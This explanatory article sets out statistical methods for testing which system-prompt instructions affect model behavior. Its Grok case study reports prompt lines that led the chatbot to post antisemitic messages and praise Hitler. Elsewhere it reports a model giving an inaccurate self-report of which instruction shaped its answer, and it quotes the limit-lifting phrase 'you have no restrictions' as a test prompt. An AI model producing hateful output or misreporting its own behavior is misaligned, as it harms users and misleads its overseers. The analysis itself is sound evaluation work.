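# Designing experiments to find which system prompt instructions change model behavior

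## System prompts and the basic terms of experimental design

A system prompt is the standing text that an operator places before every conversation with a language model. The operator is whoever runs the product, such as a bank with a support chatbot. Much of the text usually consists of instructions, which are separable sentences or rules such as "Ask before deleting a file." The design of experiments is a branch of statistics that engineers use to find which of many adjustable settings affect a product. The same methods can show which instructions change a model's behavior and which an operator could delete without loss.

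Anthropic's *System prompts* briefly describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, uses system prompts in its web, desktop and mobile apps. Every conversation in these apps starts with a system prompt that supplies current information and encourages certain behaviors, such as discussing topics factually and objectively. Anthropic updates the text periodically. Coding agents, programs in which a model reads and edits files and runs commands, also load a file of standing instructions from the project they work on, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. This file is separate from the system prompt but does much the same job. Many of these files are public, along with their edit histories, so they are the best source for seeing how standing instructions accumulate.

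### How prompts grow

Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md grow a line at a time. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, followed 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 public code repositories. The number of instructions more than tripled on average over the life of a file, and the median file ended up with 39. People seldom deleted a single line. About two thirds of the deleted instructions were lost in rewrites that removed at least three quarters of a file at once, after which the file started growing again. The older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. Chakrabarti attributes the growth to forgetting, because adding a line is easy but deleting one safely requires knowing why it was added, and only 0.9% of the instructions came with a recorded reason.

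Developers often add instructions to correct a model's mistakes. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 99 developers, and 78% said they change their rules mainly to correct the AI's errors, typically by adding a new prohibition and leaving the existing rules alone. In the edit histories from the same study, however, more than half of 1,540 changes added context or elaborated a rule. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) records this process in one personal project, where the policy was to turn every repeatable mistake into a written rule or an automated check. The main rule file grew from 916 words to 3,543 in 14 days. An automatic size limit then brought it down, and the rules moved into other files.

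### What a line costs

The model processes the whole prompt with every request, so each line adds tokens, the word fragments that providers bill for. It is unclear how much this matters overall. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites Gloaguen and colleagues, who found that instruction files raised token costs by more than 20% without consistently improving results. Chakrabarti cites Lulla and colleagues, who found that agents with an instruction file ran faster and wrote fewer tokens.

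Instructions in a prompt can also conflict. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 freely downloadable models pairs of instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as two different naming styles for the same field. When both instructions were in one message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either, depending on the model. A keyword search found that at most 2.92% of replies flagged or hedged the conflict. If an operator tries to correct a prompt by adding a line at the end, models will therefore tend to follow the old line instead, and the output will seldom show that the two conflict. Larger commercial models may cope better. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar describes requests to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that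 contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments." Shihipar writes that Claude could generally work out what the user wanted, but only after more careful reasoning.

The ban on comments also shows that an instruction can cause problems in cases its writer did not have in mind. Anthropic had told Claude Code to write no comments by default because older models often wrote incorrect ones. But some very complex code needs long comments, and some users want them. (Anthropic has since removed over 80% of that system prompt for its newest models.) In *ZORO* (2026), a study of rule following in coding agents, agents tended to obey rules "to the letter" even where this departed from what the writer meant. An instruction can also become outdated when the model changes. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* advises developers to revisit instructions like "be concise" when they switch,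 since the new model is more concise by default.

None of this establishes that long prompts are bad. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code to measure how often it followed an instruction to begin every function with a particular marker comment. McMillan varied the length of the configuration file from 25 to 500 lines and, in some sessions, added a second file with a contradictory instruction. Neither change had a detectable effect on compliance. But the marker instruction was about as easy as an instruction can be, and compliance with harder ones may well fall more. Any harm from adding a line should therefore be measured in each case.

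### Why reading the prompt, or asking the model, is not enough

A plainly worded instruction may have no effect on a model's behavior. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four coding agents on the rules that open-source projects set for AI contributions. Quoting the disclosure rule to the agent word for word raised compliance in three of the four, in one case from 37% to 77%. When the quoted rule required the agent to withhold its contribution, compliance stayed at 0% for three agents and reached only 10% for the fourth. An operator could not have predicted this difference from the wording of the two rules.

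The same prompt text can also help on one task and hurt on another. When an experiment in *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) deleted the part of a prompt that assigned the model a role, the score rose by 0.021 on a question-answering dataset and fell by 0.074 on a test of tool use. Even prolonged testing by the people who wrote an instruction can miss its effect. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a limit on answer length that passed weeks of internal tests but still hurt coding quality.

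Asking a model which instructions affect its behavior can give the wrong answer. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) checked such answers against behavior in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. One of their prompts contained an arithmetic problem about a jigsaw puzzle, a request for the answer in hours, and an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. They removed each part in turn and sampled five answers each time. Removing the request for hours changed all five answers, but removing the instruction to give a smaller number changed none, because Claude Opus 4.7 had already been ignoring it. When asked which part mattered most, the model picked the instruction it had ignored.

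Zeng and colleagues chose that case to illustrate a failure, and it is not typical. Six leading models scored about 0.81 out of 1 on questions of this kind. But a raw score can be high because a model's behavior is easy to guess, so the researchers subtracted the score of a dummy predictor that uses only the model's general habits. The best of 18 models averaged 0.147 across nine kinds of question on the resulting scale, where 0 means no better than the dummy and 1 is the maximum. The puzzle prompt also had only three parts, while the median instruction file has 39. The researchers suggest that self-reports can supply hypotheses, which seems about right. An operator can ask the model which instructions might be affecting its behavior and then test them.

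### The same prompt, different outputs

Testing is difficult because the same prompt and task can lead to different results. A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Each draw affects all the text that follows.

Zeng and colleagues' coding examples show this on a small scale. They used the same prompt five times to ask for a function that returns the largest element of a list. Three answers used Python's built-in function and two wrote out a loop. If two in five is the true rate, there is a 48% chance that only one of two runs of the unchanged prompt will contain a loop. So if an operator deletes a line, runs the task once and sees a loop appear, that is almost no evidence that the deletion caused it.

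Many models have had a setting called temperature that can make their outputs less random. OpenAI lists it among the parameters that GPT-6.2 does not support, so an operator cannot use it to reduce variation in that model's outputs. The operator therefore has to collect many outputs and compare averages.

### The vocabulary of experiments

Industry has long had a similar problem. JMP's *Screening Designs*, a guide from a maker of statistical software, takes the example of a manufacturing process with nine adjustable settings, from temperature to the choice of vendor, where the engineers want to separate "the vital few from the trivial many." The terms carry over to prompts with little change. Consider an invented system prompt for a coding agent, with seven instructions:

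- A: Keep the final answer under 100 words.
- B: Do not write comments in the code.
- C: Run the project's tests before finishing.
- D: Ask before deleting a file.
- E: Check that the work is correct before finishing.
- F: Do not add new software libraries.
- G: Match the style of the surrounding code.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factor | Something that the experimenter varies on purpose | Instruction C |
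| Level | One of the settings that a factor can take | C has two levels, present and absent |
| Coding | Numbers that stand for the levels: +1 for present, −1 for absent | A prompt without C has −1 for C |
| Prompt version | One particular combination of instructions present and absent | The prompt with B and G deleted and the other five in place |
| Output | One sampled answer or agent session, from one task under one prompt version | One attempt to repair a faulty date function |
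| Response | The quantity that the experimenter measures on outputs | The share of tasks passed |
| Replication | Collecting several outputs under the same conditions | Ten attempts at the date function with the same prompt version |
| Randomization | Letting chance set the order of the runs, so that outside changes do not line up with a factor | Shuffling the runs, so that a slow afternoon at the provider does not fall only on versions without C |

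In McMillan's experiment, file length was a factor with four levels, and the contradictory instruction was a factor with two. The response was the share of functions that began with the marker. McMillan ran 50 replicate sessions of each condition.

Two more terms need numbers. Suppose that the other five instructions stay in place while C and E come and go, and that the agent passes these shares of its tasks (the figures are invented):

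| | E absent | E present |
|---|---|---|
| C absent | 60% | 70% |
| C present | 70% | 72% |

The *main effect* of an instruction is the mean response with it present minus the mean with it absent, averaged over the settings of the other instructions. For C, that is 71% minus 65%, or 6 points. An *interaction* is how much the effect of one instruction depends on whether another is present. C adds 10 points when E is absent but only 2 when E is present, since both instructions lead the agent to check its work.

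Interactions of this kind make pruning risky. Deleting either C or E alone from the full prompt lowers the score by 2 points, which might seem acceptable for a shorter prompt, but deleting both lowers it by 12. Chakrabarti points out that ruling out all such interactions would require testing every subset of the instructions. A file with 39 instructions has about 550 billion subsets.

### The vocabulary of evidence

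Real percentages would also vary by chance. Suppose the 60% and 70% in the column without E each come from 100 independent outputs. The *null hypothesis* is that C makes no difference when E is absent and the 10-point gap is due to chance. A *false positive* is declaring an effect when the null hypothesis is true.

The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's project, the agent left outdated numbers in the documentation in 3 of 3 runs without a certain automated check and in 0 of 2 runs with it. If the check had no effect, the three failures were equally likely to fall on any three of the five runs. There are ten ways to choose three runs from five, and only one puts every failure in the group without the check, so the p-value is 0.10. For the invented comparison of 60% with 70%, it is about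 0.14. People often misread a p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Many researchers declare an effect when the p-value is below 0.05, which gives a false positive for about one in twenty of the instructions that have no effect.

The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to sampling alone. For the 10-point difference, it is about 6.7 points. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. It usually extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. Here it runs from −3 to +23 points, so the data are compatible with either a slightly harmful instruction or a very valuable one.

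*Power* is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With 100 outputs per version and the 0.05 threshold, an experiment would detect a true 10-point effect only about a third of the time. In McMillan's simulations, the experiment had at least 98% power to detect a 15-point shift in compliance, but 70% power to detect a 10-point shift due to file length. Its failure to find an effect of length is therefore good evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence against a modest one.

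An operator with the seven-line prompt has three questions to answer. The first is what to measure and what to compare it with, since C's effect in the invented table is 10, 6 or 2 points depending on the comparison. The second is how to measure the effects of seven instructions, or 39, without running every combination. The third is when the evidence justifies keeping or deleting a line, given that keeping a useless line and deleting a useful one rarely do equal harm.

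## What counts as the effect of an instruction

The effect of an instruction is a difference between the responses to two prompts, one that contains the instruction and one that does not. Both prompts also contain other text, and the size of the difference, sometimes even its sign, depends on what that text is. Consider a second invented prompt, again for a coding assistant with seven instructions, but with new letters:

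- A: Run the tests before finishing.
- B: Keep answers under 100 words.
- C to G: Five other lines, none of which changes the share of tasks that the assistant passes.

Suppose that the operator knows the true pass rates, so that chance plays no part for now:

| | B absent | B present |
|---|---|---|
| A absent | 67% | 65% |
| A present | 79% | 69% |

Running the tests helps much more when there is no word limit. Perhaps the assistant, trying to be brief, stops working through the test failures.

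### Four definitions

The simplest experiment adds one instruction to an empty prompt. Added alone, instruction A raises the pass rate from 67% to 79%, and instruction B lowers it to 65%.

The *removal effect* of an instruction is the response with the deployed prompt, the one in use with all its instructions present, minus the response with that instruction deleted. The model passes 69% of tasks with the deployed prompt and would pass 65% without A, so the removal effect of A is +4 points. Without B it would pass 79%, so the removal effect of B is −10 points. An operator who had tested B only on its own would have seen a loss of 2 points, and might well have accepted that for shorter answers.

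The main effect averages over the settings of the other instructions. The *Shapley value* of an instruction is the average change in the response when that instruction is added, over all possible orders of adding the instructions one at a time to an empty prompt. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide the proceeds of joint work. Adding A gains 12 points in the half of the orders where it comes before B and 4 points in the half where it comes after, so its Shapley value is 8 points.

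| Measure | Comparison | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding to an empty prompt | This instruction alone, minus no instructions | 79 − 67 = +12 | 65 − 67 = −2 |
| Removal effect | The deployed prompt, minus the same prompt without this instruction | 69 − 65 = +4 | 69 − 79 = −10 |
| Main effect | Mean with the instruction, minus mean without it | 74 − 66 = +8 | 67 − 73 = −6 |
| Shapley value | Mean change when the instruction goes in, over all orders | (12 + 4) / 2 = +8 | (−2 − 10) / 2 = −6 |

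The Shapley value is attractive because it divides up a total without remainder. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which applies it to models that read images, lists four properties that only the Shapley value has together. For a prompt, the first is that the values of all the instructions add up to the whole prompt's effect. The second is that two instructions that contribute equally to every combination get equal values, and the third is that an instruction that never changes anything gets zero. The fourth is that if an operator adds two measured responses together, each instruction's value for the sum is the sum of its values for the two responses. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) relies on the first property to divide a prompt's score among its 49 components. In the invented prompt, the Shapley values of +8 and −6 add up to +2, which is the deployed prompt's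 69% minus the empty prompt's 67%. The effects of removing each instruction add up to −6, and the effects of adding each to an empty prompt add up to +10, so neither sum equals the whole prompt's effect.

These guarantees assume that each prompt version has one fixed response. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that some of them can fail when a model's outputs are random, depending on the implementation. An operator who estimates the values from a limited number of outputs will usually find a small effect for C, even though its true value is zero.

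With two instructions, the main effect and the Shapley value are equal. With three or more they can differ, because they weight the combinations differently. In a prompt with seven instructions, there are 64 possible settings of the other six for each instruction. The main effect gives every setting the same weight, 1/64. The Shapley value gives a setting with *s* of the other instructions present the weight *s*!(6 − *s*)!/7!, which is 1/7 when none or all of the six are present. So the main effect mostly reflects prompts that contain about half of the other instructions, while the Shapley value gives much more weight to prompts that contain almost none or almost all of them. The two agree for the invented prompt only because C to G do nothing.

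### Redundant instructions

Suppose instead that the prompt has no word limit but contains "Run the tests before finishing" and "Do not finish while a test is failing". Either line gets the assistant to run the tests, so the pass rate is 79% with one or both lines and 67% with neither. Each line therefore has a removal effect of zero. An operator who tests each deletion separately, finds no loss and deletes both lines will lower the pass rate by 12 percentage points.

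The main effect and the Shapley value are both +6 for each line, so both show that the lines matter. *TracLLM* (2025), which presents a method for tracing a model's output back to texts in a long input, proves more generally that if any one of several texts is enough to produce the output, each has a positive Shapley value, because each is added first in some of the orders. With three interchangeable lines instead of two, each line has a Shapley value of 4 points and a main effect of 3, so the Shapley values still add up to 12 but the main effects add up to only 9.

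Adding up removal effects can also overstate what a group of instructions contributes. If two lines work only in combination and together add 12 points, deleting either one loses all 12. The two removal effects then add up to 24 points, twice what the pair contributes.

Overlap of this sort seems to occur in real instruction files. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents*, used a program to rewrite a rule file repeatedly until it made an agent's code much shorter. On 40 tasks, the agent wrote an average of 1,040.6 characters of code with no rules and 454.1 with the final file, a reduction of about 586. The researchers then sorted the file's 16 sections into six groups and deleted one group at a time. The resulting increases in code length add up to only about 325 characters. Most of the other 261 presumably come from reductions that more than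 one group can produce, although with only 40 tasks, chance may explain some of the gap.

The same pattern appears in software built around models. In *NoeVera* (2026), removing any one component of a research system lowered its score by at most 0.03, while replacing the whole arrangement lowered it by 0.10 to 0.12. Small effects from removing single parts are therefore ambiguous. *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026) found that deleting any one of six parts of a prompt changed a quality score of 0.931 by no more than 0.021. The six parts may hardly matter, or the remaining parts may make up for the one removed. The study sensibly also reports how each part performs alone.

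### Which effect a deletion decision needs

There is a simple argument that someone deciding whether to delete a line should look at its removal effect:

1. The operator has two options, the deployed prompt as it is and the same prompt without the line.
2. In a choice between two options, what matters is how their results differ.
3. The removal effect is that difference, for whatever response the operator cares about.
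4. The other three measures consist partly or wholly of comparisons between prompts that are not among the options.

The other measures are therefore useful for this decision only to the extent that they help predict the removal effect. For the invented prompt, the main effect of A suggests that deleting A would lower the score by 8 points, but deleting it actually lowers the score by 4. The main effect of B suggests that deleting B would raise the score by 6, but deleting it actually raises the score by 10. An operator who relied on the main effects would still be right to delete B and keep A here.

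Different measures of an instruction's effect can also differ in sign. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five pairs of rules with Claude Code on 35 bug-fixing tasks, running each pair with neither rule, each rule alone and both. For one pair, the agent passed 71.4% of tasks with neither rule, 54.3% with only the first, 65.7% with only the second and 71.4% with both. Adding the first rule to an empty prompt therefore lowers the pass rate by 17.1 points, and its main effect, averaged over prompts with and without the second rule, is −5.7 points. But removing it from the two-rule prompt also lowers the pass rate, by 5.7 points, so an operator using both rules who relied on either of the other measures would delete a useful rule. Some of this may be chance, since 5.7 points is only two tasks out of 35 and the pass rate with no rules varied from 68.6% to 74.3%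 across the five pairs.

Those who prefer main effects have two replies. The first is that main effects can be estimated more precisely from the same number of outputs. Suppose an operator can generate 800 outputs. Measuring seven removal effects takes eight prompt versions (the deployed prompt and one for each deletion), so with an equal split each comparison uses 200 outputs. If the operator instead varies all seven instructions at once, with each one present in half of the outputs, every main effect estimate uses all 800. At a pass rate of around 70%, this reduces the standard error from about 6.5 percentage points to about 3.2.

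The other reply is that the first premise is wrong, because operators seldom make a single deletion and then leave a prompt alone, as the growth and rewrites in Chakrabarti's survey illustrate. A removal effect describes a line's value in one exact prompt, which may not exist next month. A main effect averages that value over many possible versions of the rest of the prompt, so it should hold for more of the prompts to come.

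This second reply is weaker than it looks because a main effect averages over random subsets of the current instructions, and most of those subsets are prompts that nobody would deploy. For a file with 39 lines, each subset would typically contain about half of the other lines. Future prompts are more likely to contain most of the current lines plus some new ones, and a main effect includes no comparisons in which new lines are present.

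The choice among the four measures matters more when instructions interact strongly. Without interactions, all four would be equal. Zhang and colleagues found that the combined result was within 10 points of the sum of the separate effects for three of their five pairs, and differed from it by 11.4 and 22.9 points for the other two. Five pairs are too few to show how common strong interactions are, and estimating an interaction requires a design that varies both instructions together. Until then, an operator can use main effects to find lines that look useless, and then compare the deployed prompt with a version that lacks all of them. This comparison measures the removal effect of the whole group, so it would show the 12-point loss from removing the redundant pair, which separate deletions do not.

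### What takes the line's place

So far "absent" has meant deleted. But deleting a line also makes the prompt shorter and moves the later lines up, and any of these changes could affect the outputs. Some experimenters therefore put other text in its place. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), a study of how a model's earlier replies affect its later ones, replaced those replies with neutral text in two ways. One replacement was short. The other repeated the neutral text until it had as many words as the original reply, so that a difference from the original could not be due to length in words. (The match is only approximate from the model's side, since models read tokens and not words.)

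An experiment can also replace an instruction with an older version, in which case the "effect" is the difference between the two wordings. *From Monolithic to Modular* reports on a method that improves prompts one segment at a time. To measure what each segment contributed, the experiment deleted the role and the answer format but restored the original wording of the task description and the background. Restoring the original background changed the score on a question-answering dataset by 0.000, so rewriting the background did not help there. This result does not show that an operator could delete the background, although it appears in the same table as the results of real deletions.

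A model could become more careful because its prompt contains some instructions, whatever they require, just as patients in a drug trial may feel better because they have taken a pill, whatever is in it. Drug trials account for this by giving the comparison group an inert pill that looks the same, and neutral text can serve as the placebo in a prompt experiment. An operator needs three versions of the prompt: one with the instruction, one without it, and one with unrelated text of the same length and style in its place. The difference in behavior between the first and third versions is the effect of the instruction's content, and the difference between the second and third is the effect of having some text there.

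Zhang and colleagues ran a large experiment of this kind. They collected 679 rule files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tested several selections of rules on 58 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects. They chose tasks that the agent sometimes passed and sometimes failed, so that rules could change the result.

| Rules in the prompt | Tasks passed |
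|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Random | 63.8% |
| Curated by experts | 63.8% |
| Popular | 60.3% |
| From the wrong domain | 58.6% |
| From the matching domain | 56.9% |
| Shuffled | 56.9% |
| Left in their native format | 56.9% |

Taken at face value, these results mean that the presence of rules added 13.8 points and the content of the curated rules added nothing. The researchers suggest that rule files act as "context primes", text that nudges the model to work more carefully regardless of the details. They advise developers to include some rules and not to spend effort on the wording.

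It is unclear from the table whether rules of any kind helped. No single condition differed significantly from the empty prompt (p = 0.077 for random rules and 0.115 for curated ones). The researchers rely instead on all seven conditions beating the empty prompt, which would happen with probability 0.008 if each were equally likely to land above or below it. That calculation treats the seven comparisons as independent, but all seven used the same set of runs without rules. If those runs scored low by chance, every condition could come out ahead. A second experiment suggests that this happened, because with three runs per task, the agent passed 60.3% of tasks without rules. Against that figure, random and curated rules are 3.5 points ahead, popular rules are level, and the other four conditions are behind.

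Random rules are also an odd placebo, closer to a different treatment than to an inactive one. Zhang and colleagues drew them from files that developers had written for coding agents, so much of the text was probably sensible advice about code. The researchers propose a sharper test, comparing a full file with a single sentence such as "follow best practices", but leave it to future work.

Text with no useful content can still make a model's answers worse. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) examined a method in which a model reads several candidate solutions to a problem before answering, and found that the model did worse this way than when it solved the problem afresh. In a placebo condition, the model instead read similarly long solutions to unrelated problems, and this reproduced much of the loss. But 104 of the 192 wrong answers in that condition matched an answer to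 one of the unrelated problems, so the model was apparently copying from text meant to be irrelevant.

Comparing the prompt with and without a line is the right test for deciding whether to delete it, since no operator would deploy filler in its place. Replacing the line with unrelated placebo text is more useful for finding out why it works. If the placebo works as well as the line, rewording the line is probably a waste of time.

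### Rare triggers and paraphrases

The instruction "Ask before deleting a file" can matter only when the assistant is about to delete a file. Suppose this happens in 1% of tasks, and the instruction raises the share of those tasks that the assistant handles acceptably from 20% to 90%. Its effect is then 70 percentage points on those tasks and 0.7 points over all tasks. A test on ordinary tasks would almost certainly miss the 0.7-point effect, while a few dozen tasks that involve deleting files would be enough to detect the 70-point effect.

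Both figures are correct but have different uses. The larger one shows whether the instruction works and is far easier to measure. The smaller one is the change in average performance, which includes the instruction's effect on every other task. If the instruction makes the assistant slightly too hesitant and lowers performance by 1 point on the other 99% of tasks, its overall effect is about −0.3 points. An operator might still keep it, because losing a file can be much worse than failing a task, but that requires a judgment about rare harms that can't be made from an average.

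Testing an instruction on the cases it was written for works only if those cases occur during the test. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recreated five past failures of a personal coding agent, each with and without the rule or automated check that had fixed it, in 30 sessions that took ten minutes and cost about $3.55 in total. Only one of the five scenarios both removed a written rule and reached the situation the rule was for. In that scenario, the agent behaved correctly in all six runs, with or without the rule. In a scenario about a destructive command, the agent never tried to run the command, so the test could not show whether the safeguard still worked. In another, the agent declined the task because a different rule told it to put urgent deadlines first.

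An experiment tests a particular string of words, while the operator usually wants to know about the request they express, which could be worded in other ways. In a further experiment by Zhang and colleagues, two of the 18 rules given to the agent are nearly paraphrases of each other. One was to make "minimal, targeted changes that directly address the issue", and the other was not to refactor (reorganize) unrelated code or add unnecessary features. Deleting the first from the full set lowered the score by 2.9 points, and deleting the second lowered it by 20.0.

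Zhang and colleagues see this as part of a pattern in which prohibitions help more than positive directions. Chance is another possible explanation, since they tested 18 rules on 35 tasks and acknowledge that the 20-point effect would not survive a strict correction for the number of tests. The two rules also overlap. When one is removed, the other can still produce some of the same behavior, so both removal effects may understate the value of keeping changes small. An experimenter who wants to learn about the request, and not just one wording of it, can write several versions, test each in the same place in the prompt, and average the results. Testing the current wording is enough to decide whether to delete it.

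### Compliance, side effects and changes inside the model

B might raise the share of answers under 100 words from 30% to 95% and also lower the pass rate by 10 points. The first change is in *compliance*, how closely the model follows the instruction, and the second is a side effect. An operator who measured only compliance would conclude that B worked very well. Anthropic's limit on answer length, mentioned earlier, had a similar side effect.

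The rule file that Jiang and colleagues produced is a milder case. It kept the pass rate about the same or better in most of their tests and made the code much shorter. But the share of code with docstrings, the short descriptions programmers attach to functions, fell from 47% to 1%. Whether this loss matters depends on who maintains the code. An instruction has a separate effect on each outcome an operator measures, so a deletion test needs to include the outcomes the instruction might worsen as well as the one it is meant to improve.

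An average can also miss changes that matter. Zeng and colleagues measured how often the answer changes after a removal, which catches more of these changes but can also mislead. In their jigsaw puzzle problem, they also removed the puzzle's size and the workers' speed, which left nothing to calculate. Four of the five answers stayed the same, because the model gave a small round number that happened to match its original answer. By this measure, data needed to solve the problem hardly mattered.

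That example suggests a more general worry, that an instruction could change what happens inside a model without changing its outputs. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave each of 17 freely available models 100 questions, with 20 system prompts and with none. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. Usama and Chang compared these numbers at every layer and counted a layer as changed if its similarity to the same layer without a system prompt fell below 0.95, where 1 means the same internal structure.

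In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a persona changed 50.3% of layers on average. Safety instructions changed only 7.3%, not significantly more than the 4.9% for minimal prompts. Yet a simple classifier could identify the type of prompt from any layer, with 97.8% accuracy on average. Usama and Chang conclude that the models register safety instructions without deeply acting on them.

Across the 17 models, those with more changed layers also gave more varied outputs under different prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.761. The small effect of safety instructions may be due to the test questions, which covered general topics such as factual recall, reasoning and creative writing. Most of them probably gave the model nothing to refuse, and an instruction that applies to few of the test questions should have little effect on the model's layers or its outputs. The measure also doesn't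 capture the direction of a change, since safety instructions and the opposite instruction, "you have no restrictions", changed almost the same layers.

When an operator is deciding whether to delete an instruction, a change inside the model counts as an effect only if it leads to different outputs on inputs that users might send. A large internal change with no difference in outputs is a reason to test a wider range of inputs, but not yet a reason to keep the instruction.

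### xAI's search for the lines behind Grok's posts

In July 2025, xAI had to quickly find the instructions that were making Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, post antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed a software update late on July 7 that had added outdated instructions to the bot's prompt. The update was live for 16 hours.

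xAI's explanation, part of which Willison (2025) reproduces, describes "multiple ablations and experiments to pinpoint the main culprits." An ablation is a test that removes part of a system to see what changes. The company named three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. In xAI's account, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce hateful views already present in a thread.

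The account is plausible, and it was more than most companies disclose. But xAI did not report the rates of offensive replies with and without each line, how many outputs it had sampled, on which threads, or which comparison it had made. It named three of the eleven appended lines, but did not show how each contributed. Any one of the three may have been enough to produce the posts, in which case deleting one line at a time would have changed nothing. It is also possible that the posts needed all three, so deleting any one would have stopped them, or that one line was responsible for nearly all the harm. The effects of the other eight lines are also unknown, including the instruction to be "maximally based", internet slang for being boldly unconcerned with what others think.

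The rest of the prompt was changing too. *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* notes that these lines were separate from others that xAI had added a day earlier. PolitiFact describes an update from that weekend that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and also points to the model's training material. So the three lines may have been harmful only in combination with the newer ones, or only in that model. The Decoder reports that the revised prompt still allowed politically incorrect claims if empirical evidence supported them. This suggests that such a line was not enough to cause the posts on its own, although the added condition may be what prevented more of them.

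The repair doesn't provide much evidence about individual lines either, because xAI deleted the whole appended set and reworked the surrounding software. According to PolitiFact, Musk also replaced the model with a newer one on July 9. The New York Times compared Grok's answers to political questions under successive versions of its instructions, and The Decoder reports that by July 11 the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. This comparison also measures only the joint effect of everything that changed between versions. To separate the effects of the three named lines, xAI could have run all eight combinations of them many times on the threads that had provoked the worst replies, keeping the rest of the prompt fixed.

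## Random variation in outputs and how many are needed

How many outputs it takes to tell an instruction's real effect from chance depends on how much the results vary and on where the variation comes from. Five sources matter in a prompt experiment:

| Source | Example | Does temperature zero reduce it? | What else reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between outputs on one task | The agent repairs a date function in three attempts out of five | Partly | More outputs per task |
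| Between tasks | Running the tests helps with a faulty date function but not with a spelling mistake | No | More tasks |
| Between wordings | "Run the tests" works better than "Make sure the tests pass" | No | Several wordings |
| In the judge | Two models grade the same answer differently | Only the judge's own randomness | Several judges, human labels |
| Over time | The provider updates the model halfway through the experiment | No | Running both versions side by side |

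### What temperature zero leaves

The same prompt often gives different outputs even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable next token. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how the provider's hardware splits up the work and groups requests, and a tiny difference can change which token is most probable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran three freely available models in two agent programs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, repeating each of the six combinations ten times at its usual temperature and ten times at zero. Across ten runs with the same settings, the best and worst pass rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and temperature zero did not make the runs more consistent for any combination.

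One pair of runs at temperature zero shows how this happens. The model wrote the same 93 tokens in both runs while thinking about a change to Django, a Python web framework. In one run, it then planned to search for a particular class, searched a single file, and put the new code in the wrong place. In the other, it planned to check the source code, searched the whole directory, and solved the task.

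Lowering the temperature also changes the behavior under study. In one of the agent programs, the model DeepSWE-preview passed 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero. An operator who tests at zero but runs the product at the usual temperature would measure an instruction's effect on a noticeably worse agent than the one in the product.

Even when temperature zero makes outputs repeatable, it may only shift variation from within questions to between them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example with true/false questions, where the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Under normal sampling, the variance of a single score is 1/4, of which 1/6 is variation between answers to the same question and 1/12 is variation between questions. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so the 1/6 disappears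 but the variation between questions triples to 1/4. The total is unchanged, but repeating the questions can no longer reduce any of it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar pattern in real data from a test of reasoning about code. The split between the two kinds of variation differed at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but the total was about the same.

### The variance of an estimated effect

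Suppose that an operator runs the same *m* tasks *r* times with an instruction and *r* times without it. The variance of the estimated effect follows in four steps:

1. The instruction has a true effect on each task, and these effects differ. Call their variance across tasks *w*².
2. Outputs on one task vary around that task's true pass rate. Call this variance *s*², and assume that it is the same with and without the instruction. The mean of *r* outputs then has variance *s*²/*r*.
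3. The estimated effect on one task is the difference between two such means. Their errors are independent, so the variances add up to 2*s*²/*r*.
4. For a task drawn at random, the estimate therefore varies around the average effect with variance *w*² + 2*s*²/*r*. Averaging over *m* independent tasks divides this by *m*.

Variance of the estimated effect = (*w*² + 2*s*²/*r*) / *m*

The statistics behind this are much older than language models. Miller set out the formulas for model evaluations in 2024, when few evaluations reported error bars. Miller's formulas are slightly more general, allowing the two versions to have different variances and numbers of outputs.

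Increasing *r*, the number of outputs per task, shrinks only the second term and leaves *w*²/*m* unchanged, so repeating the same tasks cannot replace adding tasks. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, an unlimited number of answers would lower it only to about 6.6.

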